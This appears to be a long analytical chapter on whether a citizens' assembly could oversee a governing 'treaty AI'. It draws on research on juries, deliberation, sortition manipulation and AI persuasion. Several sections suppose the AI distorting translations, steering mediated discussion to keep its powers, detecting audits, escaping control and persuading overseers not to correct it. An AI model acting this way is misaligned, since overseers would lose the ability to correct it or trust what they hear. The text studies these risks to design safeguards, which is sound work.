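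Suppose the treaty assembly's briefing points to the wrong answer 20% of the time, and each of the 101 members has a 60% chance of interpreting it correctly. The majority is right 98% of the time when the briefing is sound and 2% of the time when it is misleading. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 79%. Even a million members could not get past 80%. The assembly still does much better than a single member, who would be right 56% of the time.

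A study of software for criminal courts shows the same effect with real people. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) gave 400 people online short descriptions of defendants' age, sex and criminal record, and asked them to predict whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. On average, the participants were right 62% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote among 20 participants would have been right about 86% of the time, but it was right 67% of the time. All 20 had read the same few facts, which probably explains most of the gap.

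COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts used for such predictions, scored 65% on the same defendants, so a small crowd of laypeople did about as well as the software. But Lin and colleagues (2020) found that people did worse than algorithms when they got no feedback after each guess on whether they were right. An assembly overseeing a governing AI would seldom get such feedback.

A misleading briefing is more dangerous when faults are rare. Suppose the treaty AI has a fault in 10 of every 100 reviews. A briefing that is wrong 20% of the time will report 8 of those 10 faults, but it will also report a fault in 18 of the 90 reviews without one. An assembly that always believed its briefing would correct the AI 26 times, 18 of them mistakenly. That may be tolerable for a short suspension but not for dissolution. An assembly could insist on being 95% sure before dissolving the AI, but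 then it might never be able to act. In the 2004 version of their paper, Dietrich and List proved that even an arbitrarily large jury cannot meet some standards of proof.

More sources of evidence would help more than extra members. If three teams each prepare a briefing, and each is misleading 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, at least two of the three will be sound about 90% of the time. This works only if the teams don't share data or methods, unlike the expert and the software in Michigan. *Inquiry and deliberation in judicial systems* (2016) reports computer simulations of juries in which members beyond the first 12 to 15 added almost no accuracy. A larger assembly may still be worth having because it represents people better.

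### Does discussion make people better judges?

One of the largest experiments on deliberation, America in One Room, took place near Dallas in September 2019. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited a random sample of 523 registered voters. They spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, helped by a briefing booklet and experts from opposing sides. A control group of 844 people did not attend but answered the same survey questions as the participants.

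James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) reported that, over a four-day event, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to come legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. These are large changes for such a short time, and comparison with a control group makes it likely that the event caused them. But the proposals had no agreed right answers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether participants' judgments became more accurate.

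Simon Niemeyer and colleagues tried to measure the reasoning itself in *How Deliberation Happens* (2024), comparing every pair of members in 19 forums. Their index is high when people who agree about the considerations also agree about the policy, which suggests that members' choices follow from their reasons. The index rose during most of the forums, and time spent at the start on building the group and its habits of discussion helped most.

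Niemeyer and colleagues also found that when the subject was complex and the group had skipped that early work, knowing that its decisions would directly affect policy may have made its reasoning worse. This is a warning for an assembly with override power, because its subject would be very complex and its vote would take effect directly.

Ordinary people can reason as well as politicians. Jane Suiter and colleagues compared the Irish assembly's discussions of abortion with those of the parliamentary committee that followed, and found more complex reasoning in the assembly. But ability varies within a group. Marlène Gerber and colleagues studied EuroPolis, a 2009 event in Brussels with 348 people from across the EU, and found that working-class participants were less likely to contribute to high-quality discussion. If that happened in the treaty assembly, its resemblance to the population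 would matter less, because a few members would do most of the arguing.

Discussion can also push a group towards an extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put about 60 people from two Colorado cities into small groups to discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and those from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. But when Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues (2015) had 207 people in Finland discuss immigration with facilitators and discussion rules, even the like-minded groups did not become more extreme. A citizens' assembly has facilitators and a mix of opinions, so polarisation is probably a manageable risk.

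Getting members to share what they know may be harder. Li Lu and colleagues (2012) pooled 65 studies in which each member of a group held different information, and the group could find the best answer only by combining it. These groups were eight times less likely to find that answer than groups whose members all had the full information. People mostly talk about what everyone already knows, so the fisherman may know why the fuel records are late and never mention it.

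### What panels on AI have had to decide

Several panels of ordinary people have discussed AI, but none has had to diagnose problems in an AI system. During Belgium's presidency of the EU Council in early 2024, 60 randomly selected Belgians met over three weekends to say what they wanted from the EU's approach to AI.

Landemore describes three Community Forums run by Meta. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment on Meta's virtual-reality platform. The 2023 and 2024 forums each had more than 1,000 participants and covered generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and what should happen to people's data.

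In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted online on short statements and could add their own, but they did not deliberate. Anthropic trained a model on the rules they favoured, and in some areas it was less biased than a model trained on the company's own rules. The experiment is good evidence that the public can write usable rules for an AI, but it does not show whether they can tell if an AI follows them, because Anthropic's researchers did the testing.

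The panel that came closest to overseeing AI met in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, in spring 2026 to advise the county government on its use of AI. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both report 40 members, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a reporter who attended, reports 29. The members worked for about 40 hours over three weekends.

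The members learned that the county already had AI tools that read licence plates and suggest questions to 911 operators. One group proposed that the county stop using any system if an audit finds an error rate above 15%, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. Laypeople can choose between these limits, because the choice is about how much harm to accept in return for a useful service. Auditors have to measure the error rate, and their results can be wrong. If a system's true error rate is 12% and an auditor checks 50 of its decisions, the audit has about a one in four chance of putting the rate above 15%.

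The members asked searching questions. Al Hleileh, a technology executive who spoke to them, recalls in Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* that they asked whether a system could be wrong in a particular case and not only on average, and who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision about a permit or a benefit. But they never heard from the county employees who use these tools. According to KNKX, the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, and several members objected. An assembly reviewing the treaty AI would have the same problem, because the people who know most about the AI will often work for its operator.

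The assembly passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80% support. A proposal to use AI to help employees, not replace whole departments, got 79%, one vote short if all 29 members voted. The members also asked for a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees to rate each system's risks and plan the audits. So they set the standards themselves and left most of the technical checking to others.

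### When nobody can evaluate the AI

The argument so far rests on the assumption that somebody can supply good evidence about the AI. Rost doubts that this will stay true if the AI is far more capable than any human. Theorists of government have taken for granted that the people in charge and the people checking them have roughly comparable minds. According to Rost, they never had to state this assumption because it had always held.

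His main example is accountability. An institution should let outsiders see what it does, justify its decisions to a body that can question it, and face consequences if it performs badly. If one of these checks is weak, the other two still work. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but its governor still has to testify before legislators, who have economists to advise them and can choose a different governor when the term ends.

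If nobody can follow an AI's reasoning, all three checks weaken at once. The overseers learn little from its records, can't judge its justifications, and can't tell when it deserves a penalty or be sure that it won't evade one. If three independent checks each miss a fault 20% of the time, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. But if they all rely on the same ability to evaluate the AI, and that ability fails 20% of the time, all three will miss the fault 20% of the time.

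According to Rost, people must also be able to evaluate what the AI did for two broader democratic requirements to be met. They should be able to understand the reasons for decisions that bind them and to contest those decisions effectively.

Rost treats the AI's willingness to accept correction as a separate question, because it could fail for other reasons. An AI might value being correctable, but building such an AI requires solving the alignment problem. Its design might make escape from human control impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for a system far more capable than its overseers. It might simply be unable to escape, but that contradicts the assumption that it is so capable. Rost also leaves open the possibility that a capable AI would choose to accept correction, reasoning that it would govern better if people trusted it.

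Even if one of these routes worked and the AI stopped whenever the assembly told it to, the members might not know when to tell it. Rost also warns that such an AI would gradually displace human institutions as people saw it outperform them in one field after another. In the treaty case, human inspectors would retire without being replaced, and each year fewer people could check the AI's work or take over from it.

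Part of Rost's conclusion follows from his definitions, because he calls the gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for the usual checks to work. The practical question is whether a particular AI doing a particular job would be past that point. People can often check work they could not have done themselves. No human could estimate every country's emissions from satellite images, but if the treaty AI reports that a supposedly closed coal plant is running, an inspector can go and look. Rost also accepts that better tools for examining AI systems may solve the problem if an AI's reasoning is hidden but not beyond human understanding.

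### Would a parliament or a panel of experts do better?

Rost's argument applies to every human overseer, including judges and legislators. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, as long as they received written warnings about the program's limits. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, far less capable than a governing AI, but its maker claimed its workings as a trade secret and the court could not compel disclosure.

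Legislators depend on advisers much as an assembly depends on its secretariat, but they have more time to learn. Someone who has sat on a technology committee for ten years knows which witnesses have been wrong before, while someone chosen by lot for a few weekends does not. A standing assembly with terms of two or three years would narrow this gap, though its members would still have less experience than long-serving politicians.

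Specialists have a bigger advantage on questions of fact. A good engineer could find a fault in the treaty AI that neither an assembly nor a parliament would notice. This advantage shrinks as the AI becomes harder for the engineer to follow, and at Rost's extreme it might disappear. Until then, an assembly's competence on such questions is largely the ability to judge which specialists to believe.

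Rost considers the reply that overseers can judge an AI by its results without understanding how it works, and he sees two obstacles. The AI may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and it may be able to predict and influence the measures its overseers use. If reported emissions fell by 10% in the treaty AI's first five years, the cause might be a recession, or the AI might have found a way to lower the reported figures without lowering actual emissions.

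These obstacles are serious for a broad question, such as whether the AI has helped the climate, but matter less for narrow ones. Anybody can compare the fines with the size of the states that paid them. The treaty could also require human inspectors to decide one case in twenty as well, picked at random, without telling the AI which ones. The assembly could then compare their decisions with the AI's. This would also keep some people skilled enough to do the job. Disagreement wouldn't prove the AI was wrong, since the inspectors might be, but it would show the members where to look. Rost himself suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

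Hearing experts who disagree with one another should help too. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about a short story they were not allowed to read. When two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers and quoted from the text, the judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time. When they heard from only one reader, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time.

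But both debaters in that experiment understood the story. If no human understands why the treaty AI chose its formula for fines, two opposing experts can only offer competing guesses. Members would probably side with whichever expert sounded more confident, or with whatever most specialists believed.

For such cases, an assembly needs a rule for acting without a diagnosis. It could give the operator a month to justify a disputed decision, and suspend the AI unless two independent teams of specialists can confirm the justification. How much unexplained behaviour to tolerate is a matter of values, so ordinary people are well placed to set that limit. A strict limit would restrict the AI to decisions that humans can check, which would remove some of the ability that made it worth appointing.

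## Who could capture the assembly or steer it from within?

Choosing members by lottery removes one common way to capture a public body, which is to fund its members' election campaigns. Bribes and threats could still work. The people who run the lottery, select the evidence and draft the proposals can also influence the result, less visibly, and AI tools may soon do much of that work.

### Does a lottery keep money out?

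The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has argued for years that choosing lawmakers by lot helps protect them from capture. He would replace elected legislatures with about 20 bodies of randomly chosen citizens, each responsible for one area of policy, whose members serve for three years. *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People* (Guerrero 2025) restates his case, which starts from the influence of wealthy donors on both main American parties. Politicians need money to win elections, so donors have a hold on them before they take office. Someone chosen by lottery needs no campaign and owes nobody for the seat. Lobbyists can't groom future members because nobody knows who they will be, and members don't need to raise money for re-election. Guerrero would also pay members a significant salary, according to Rutgers University's *Replacing elections with random selection could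 free the legislature*.

*Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (Landa and Pevnick, 2020) draws the opposite conclusion from the lack of re-election. A politician who wants another term can do only so much for someone who pays them before voters object, but an assembly member who will be out of office anyway has no such reason to hold back. A company can also influence current members without handing over cash, by gaining a reputation for giving helpful former members well-paid jobs.

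Landa and Pevnick consider several defences and find problems with each. Relying on civic duty means expecting members to turn down large rewards even though one person's honesty makes little difference to the system. Harsh penalties for corruption would deter cautious people from serving, so the assembly would fill up with risk-takers. Compulsory service would fix that, but they think it takes away too much freedom. They also see a trade-off in term length. Short terms leave members dependent on officials, who can delay an unwelcome decision until a new group arrives, while long terms give lobbyists time to get to know the members. Two or three years in a standing assembly would help members learn about the treaty AI, but would also make them easier to bribe.

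Past assemblies have rarely had corruption scandals, but that is weak evidence that they resist bribery, because few people would pay much to change advice. A binding vote on the treaty AI would be worth far more. Suppose suspension needs a majority and only 45 of 100 members support it. A country facing a billion-dollar fine could pay six other members a million dollars each to switch sides and win the vote 51 to 49.

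A secret ballot makes bribery harder, since the briber can't check that members voted as promised. Equality by Lot's *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024) points out that it helps less if the debates are public, because lobbyists can reward people for what they say. A briber could also promise every member $100,000 if the AI is suspended, without needing to know how anyone voted. But that offer has to reach many people, any of whom could report it, so a large reward for reporting bribes would be worth the money.

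Guerrero's argument still fits this assembly better than it fits a legislature. Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that sortition holds more promise for overseeing powerful people than for making laws, because lawmaking is so open-ended that whoever manages the process gains a lot of discretion. Deciding whether an AI has broken published limits is a narrower task, so organisers have less room to steer it, but a briber also knows exactly which vote to buy.

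### Protecting members as courts protect jurors

Juries are small groups of ordinary people who make valuable decisions, and courts already protect them. Courts summon jurors shortly before a trial, keep deliberations private and can hide jurors' names in dangerous cases. Tampering with a jury is a crime, and a judge who suspects it can dismiss jurors or start again. These measures don't always work. After suspected tampering ended a trial over an armed robbery at Heathrow, England's Court of Appeal decided that even expensive police protection might not keep a new jury safe, so a judge sitting alone heard the case and convicted four men in 2010.

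An assembly could copy the late summons, secrecy and criminal penalties used to protect juries, but its members would be exposed to outside influence for longer. Most trials last days or weeks, but Assos and colleagues note that months often pass between an assembly's selection and its first meeting, which gives anyone with a list of names time to approach the members.

Protection for jurors also depends on the police wanting an honest verdict. In an authoritarian country, the police may be the ones threatening the assembly member. A secret ballot would not fully protect that member, since a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted. The assembly could avoid this by announcing only whether a motion had passed, but a government could still threaten to punish all its citizens in the assembly if the vote went the wrong way. The treaty could help some members by letting them and their close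 families settle abroad afterwards, but few could take all their relatives, and no measure borrowed from courts solves the problem of threats from a member's own government.

### Getting a friendly member into the assembly

Someone who wants a reliable vote could also try to influence who gets a seat, for example by rigging the random draw. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* explains how the public can check the draw. Organisers can publish an anonymised, numbered list of possible panels before picking one live. Volunteers can then count the panels that include them to work out their chance of being selected, which is 5.2% for someone on 52 of 1,000 panels.

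The live draw has to be random as well. Eddie Tipton, who ran information security for an association of American state lotteries, hid code in its random-number software that made the winning numbers predictable on certain dates. He and his accomplices won several jackpots before his arrest in 2015. An assembly could avoid relying on one insider by asking ten rival organisations to each choose a number from 0 to 999. They would submit their numbers sealed, open them together, add them up and use the last three digits of the total to pick the panel. If just one organisation chose at random and kept its number secret until the opening, every panel would be equally likely. The rules would also need to penalise any organisation that refused to reveal its number.

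The pool of volunteers is easier to influence than the draw. Suppose 1% of people belong to a movement that wants to keep the AI running regardless of the consequences, and it tells its supporters to accept any invitation they receive. If organisers invite 10,000 people at random, about 100 will belong to the movement, and all of them will accept. If only 3% of the other 9,900 accept, the movement will make up about a quarter of the pool. Quotas for age or region would not correct this if its supporters came from all ages and regions. A higher response rate would help, since the movement's share would fall to about 2% if half of the other people accepted. By raising the response rate, good pay and job protection would make the assembly both harder to infiltrate and more representative.

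### False answers

Volunteers can also lie about themselves. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, give an example based on the response rates for a real panel. A climate panel of ten reserves eight seats for people who are more concerned about climate change and two for people who are less concerned. Of the 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who answers honestly has an 8 in 96 chance of a seat, or about 8%. One who claims to be less concerned competes with four others for two seats and has a 40% chance. If that person is selected, people who really are less concerned lose one of their two seats.

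Leximin, the widely used method that makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, can make lying even more rewarding. Flanigan and colleagues proved that in some pools, however large, a single liar can go from no chance of selection to a certain seat, because Leximin does little to limit the highest chances. If a liar claims a rare combination of traits that is needed to include many other volunteers, Leximin puts the liar on every panel it might draw. The concern is practical, since *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) reports that at least 40 assemblies have used one of the selection algorithms from this line of research.

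Manipulation-robust selection limits how much anyone can gain by lying. One approach, called Minimax, makes the highest chance as low as possible, but it often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan, who wrote *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks. In its main version, the software minimises

highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance.

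Suppose the average chance of being chosen is 10%. If the highest chance is 40% and the lowest is 2%, the score is 40/10 + 10/2 = 9. A lottery with a highest chance of 30% and a lowest of 2.5% scores 30/10 + 10/2.5 = 7, so the software would choose it over the first. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks protected the volunteers least likely to be chosen nearly as well as Leximin did, and limited manipulation nearly as well as Minimax did. Its theoretical guarantees improve as the pool grows, provided there are enough volunteers with each combination of traits.

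Goldilocks looks like a better selection algorithm for this assembly than Leximin. It still can't remove the incentive to lie, because any quota for a group that rarely volunteers gives its members better odds of being chosen. A quota on distrust of AI would be the easiest to abuse, because no document can confirm whether a volunteer distrusts AI.

### The 2018 lapse in Ireland

In January 2018, 13 new members joined the Irish assembly to replace people who had left. The polling company Red C was supposed to find members by knocking on doors in areas chosen at random. It then emerged that one of its recruiters had instead found seven of the 13 through friends and family and recruited them by phone, according to a statement by the Citizens' Assembly.

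All seven had voted at the weekend meeting on how Ireland holds referendums. The assembly removed them and set aside four of the results. These included a 52% vote on how to count ballots with more than two options and a 51% vote for spreading polling over several days. With margins that narrow, seven votes could have changed the outcome. The votes on abortion, held the year before, were not affected.

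The secretariat discovered the problem through a random check of how members had been recruited. It then relied on Red C to audit Red C's own work. Red C concluded that this was an isolated incident and suspended the recruiter (RTÉ, 2018). Nothing suggests that the recruiter wanted to influence a vote, and finding replacements over Christmas may simply have been difficult. But someone who did could have used the same shortcut. An outside auditor should contact every replacement before the first vote, because removing seven people afterwards does not help if an AI has already acted on the result.

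The assembly had handled departures differently during its work on abortion. The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* explains that the chair did not replace people who left after February 2017, because newcomers would have missed too much of the evidence. This also prevents anyone from infiltrating the assembly as a replacement, but it lets anyone who can frighten members into leaving change the balance. Having alternates attend from the beginning avoids both problems, but requires paying more people.

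### How organisers shaped the French proposals

The staff can influence every member at once. They word the question, arrange the speakers, prepare the summaries and turn rough ideas into text. Suppose the treaty assembly has to vote on a one-year suspension. The staff could describe the same decision as "Should the AI stop fining countries until it treats them fairly?" or "Should the world stop enforcing its climate treaty for a year?", and the two wordings would probably get different votes.

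France's climate convention is the best-documented example of this influence. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) describes a governance committee that set the agenda and the procedures. The prime minister chose its two co-chairs, both from think tanks, and they appointed 13 others from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. Two more seats rotated among the convention's members. The committee divided the subject among five groups, covering housing, work, transport, food and consumption, and members were assigned to the groups at random.

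Between sessions, facilitators compiled the members' ideas, 19 experts assessed them, and six legal advisers put them into legal language. The members then worked on the revised versions. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the organisers, especially the governance committee, had "significant framing effects" but that members remained free to make their own choices. For instance, members took a carbon tax off the agenda, asked for and got a seventh session, and voted down a proposal to cut the working week from 35 to 28 hours.

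This conclusion is plausible, and the researchers had unusually good access. But the governance committee had invited them, and one of the study's 30 authors, Jean-Michel Fourniau, sat on that committee. Some of the facts they report also suggest that members depended heavily on the staff. The experts gave members only rough estimates of how much each measure would cut emissions, a few days before the final vote, and no estimate for the whole package. Members therefore voted without knowing whether their proposals would meet the 40% target they had been given.

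According to the Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Méthodologie suivie par le comité légistique* (2020), the governance committee asked the lawyers to prioritise the measures that were simplest to draft and those that would cut emissions most. This was a sensible use of six people's time, but it gave organisers a say in which ideas became usable legal text. When members later voted on what to send to a referendum, they could choose only from measures considered legally suitable, and they rejected most of these.

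Fourniau's *Gouverner une Assemblée citoyenne ?* (2022) is an insider's account of how much power the committee held. The committee combined strategic direction, scientific advice and organisation, which other countries more often give to separate bodies. Fourniau also quotes co-chair Thierry Pech, who wrote that the convention could in principle have started by electing a few members to write its rules and set its agenda. That would be hard for 150 strangers with a few weekends, but a standing assembly could do it, with experienced members helping new ones.

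### Choosing and checking the staff

Letting members choose their own experts would weaken the staff's control, but it isn't enough. Michigan's commissioners hired their own advisers and still followed bad legal advice. People new to a subject often have to choose experts by reputation or from names the staff suggest. It would be safer to pay for rival teams from the start. In the treaty case, the states that had complained and the AI's operator could each appoint a team, with the same budget, access to the same records and the right to question the other. Members could appoint a third team to look for what both had left out. Using rival teams costs more and takes longer, so it suits a decision to renew or dissolve the AI better than an emergency.

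Publishing the briefings, the speakers' interests and every draft would let outsiders look for omissions. Publishing members' discussions is riskier, because bribers and governments could learn from them whom to approach. The French committee closed the group discussions and the drafting to the public from the sixth session on to protect members from outside pressure, but this also hid how much the organisers influenced the final text. A better rule would be to publish everything that staff give members, including staff edits to proposals, while keeping small-group discussions private.

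A separate oversight body could enforce these rules. France's convention had three guarantors who monitored its impartiality and reported after each session. Terra Nova's *Citizen's Climate Convention* proposes making the organisers' independence, varied sources of information and transparency legal requirements that bind both the organisers and the authority that calls an assembly. Pech, who runs the think tank Terra Nova, has held the power that these requirements would limit.

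The overseers of an assembly on a governing AI would need the power to stop a vote when they found serious bias. They could be chosen by lot from former members, like East Belgium's permanent council, which would make them harder for the operator to control than people the operator appointed. They could hire professional auditors. They would also need a deadline, or anyone who wanted to protect the AI could delay the vote with endless complaints.

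### AI tools inside the assembly

AI is an attractive substitute for some of this staff. At the Global Assembly, members depended on interpreters who shortened their stories and, in one case, apparently invented opinions for them. Software could translate for everyone at low cost, summarise thousands of pages and help groups find wording they can agree on.

The best-known experiment with the last of these tasks is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published the results in *Science* in 2024. Participants in small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafted several statements for the group, and another predicted how each person would rank them. A voting rule combined these predictions to find the statement with the broadest support. Participants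 criticised it, and the system revised it.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the study. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. The revised statements also took account of minority criticisms. Results were similar in an online assembly with a representative sample of the population. These early results are promising, but the human mediators were not professionals and the system did not check facts. People can also agree on a statement because it is vague.

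Later research gives more reasons for caution. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals and found that the AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly. In a treaty briefing, such a summary could turn a finding about three Pacific states into a claim about all small countries. In experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), a writing assistant with biased suggestions shifted people's views on political issues, and warning them about the bias did not prevent this. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found that they were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. None of these studies involved an assembly with real power, where someone might have a reason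 to bias the tools.

Random checks would catch careless errors more easily than deliberate ones. Suppose members make 10,000 statements and human interpreters check 200 of the translations. If the translation software distorts 100 statements at random, the interpreters have about an 87% chance of checking at least one of them. If it distorts only the five that matter most, the chance falls to about 10%. Human interpreters should therefore check all the evidence and arguments on which the final vote depends, in addition to a random sample.

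### If the governing AI supplies the tools

These risks become much more serious if the treaty AI, or a close copy of it, does the translating and summarising. Members would depend on the system they were meant to judge to learn what it had done and what other members thought about it. Without openly arguing in its own defence, it might change "the AI ignored our corrected records" to "the AI did not receive our corrected records", and members who didn't speak the original language would never know.

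The governing AI could also influence the assembly by mediating its discussions. A system that can predict how members will rank different statements can also search for one that most of them will accept and that leaves its own powers intact. If 60 members would accept a suspension and 70 would accept a promise to review the formula for fines, a mediator designed to find the broadest agreement would offer the promise, even if it was not trying to protect itself.

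A separate copy would help little, because it would probably share the original's goals and blind spots. Even different models can have this problem. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. A tool from a rival company is safer than a copy but not fully independent.

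The assembly should therefore use simpler tools from other developers, run them on its own computers and keep the original recordings. Auditors could also give a tool the same complaint twice, once about the treaty AI and once about an invented system, and compare the summaries. This would reveal an obvious bias, although a capable model might detect the test.

Human interpreters would still have to be available. If the treaty AI translates for the assembly, suspending it would leave the members unable to talk to one another while they decide what to do next. They might then hesitate to suspend it even if nobody had distorted the translations.

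## Could the AI persuade the assembly not to act?

An assembly reviewing the treaty AI has to hear the AI's account. If small states pay heavier fines because their fuel records have gaps, the AI may be best able to show it, and members who refused to listen could suspend a system that had done nothing wrong. But the AI could also use the hearing to talk members out of a justified correction. This could happen even if the AI has no goal of staying in office, because an operator that would lose a valuable contract if the AI were dissolved has reason to train it to do well at hearings.

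### How persuasive are AI systems?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average, and then rated it again. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points.

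The models and instructions that persuaded people best also tended to produce less accurate claims. Overall, 81% of the models' claims passed the researchers' fact-check. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts. Telling one model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive. False claims therefore look like a side effect of making many claims quickly, and an AI that told no lies might be just as persuasive.

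Those experiments did not compare AI with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did, using newer models. In the main experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | Extra shift caused by AI (points) |
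|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters competed for a £1,000 prize, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. In coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

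The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it said. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Whether listeners felt their partner had lied had almost no relationship to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

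Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Voting is an action, and AI can influence actions as well as opinions. In a further experiment, the 2026 team gave people a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI raised it by about 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), from the same research group, reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by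 more than 10 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not reliably get the most signatures, so a shift in opinion is at best a rough guide to how assembly members would vote.

Personal information may add less to an AI's persuasiveness than people fear. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems that had information about the listener were only 0.43 points more persuasive than those without it. In a smaller study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political party, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it did not clearly beat people. The Hackenburg experiments are the better test because they are far larger and isolate the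 effect of personalisation. Still, a governing AI that had followed an assembly for months would know much more about its members than their age and party.

### Fifteen minutes alone and several weeks together

Nearly all of these participants talked alone with a single advocate for a few minutes, whereas assembly members would meet for weeks, question experts who disagree with one another, and know that their vote would take effect. None of the participants had to judge the conduct of the system they were talking to. Having to do so might have made them more suspicious of it.

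Knowing that the speaker is an AI may not protect people much. Hause Lin and colleagues tested AI models that argued for real candidates and a ballot measure in the United States, Canada and Poland. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), three to five rounds of conversation changed voting intentions more than political advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect lasted over a month. The models also made inaccurate claims despite instructions to be truthful.

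Other differences suggest that the experiments understate the risk. A governing AI would be more capable than the models tested, although size alone may not add much. The 2025 experiments suggest that ten times as much computing power in training adds about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. Nobody in these experiments talked to an AI week after week, so the results don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

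Most voters are too busy or bored to spend long discussing politics with a chatbot, which both Hackenburg papers mention as a limit on AI persuasion in ordinary life. An assembly would also remove this protection, because its members would have paid time set aside for listening.

### What ten points would do to a vote

Suppose the treaty assembly has 101 members who vote independently, and each has a 55% chance of voting to halt the AI. On average, 55 or 56 members vote to halt it, give or take about five, and the chance of a majority for halting is about 84%. If the AI's testimony lowers each member's chance to 45%, the chance of that majority falls to about 16%.

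A larger assembly would be easier to sway, because persuasion by a single witness, like a misleading briefing, pushes everyone in the same direction. With 1,001 members, the same ten-point shift would lower the chance of a majority from about 99.9% to about 0.1%.

The ten-point shift is an assumption, and no experiment has measured one like it in an assembly. The example also doesn't show that the AI did anything wrong. If the members leaned towards halting it because of a false rumour, the testimony would have corrected their mistake.

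If the effect faded before the vote, the damage would be much smaller. If two of the ten points remained, each member would have a 53% chance of voting to halt the AI, and the chance of a majority would be about 73%.

### Does discussion protect the members?

The best-known evidence that the AI could persuade the assembly not to act comes from an experiment by James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003). People read an article that presented campaign finance reform either as a threat to free speech or as a way to limit special interests. Those who did not discuss it afterwards tended to adopt the view their article suggested. So did those who discussed it only with people who had read the same version, but the effect disappeared in groups where some people had read each version.

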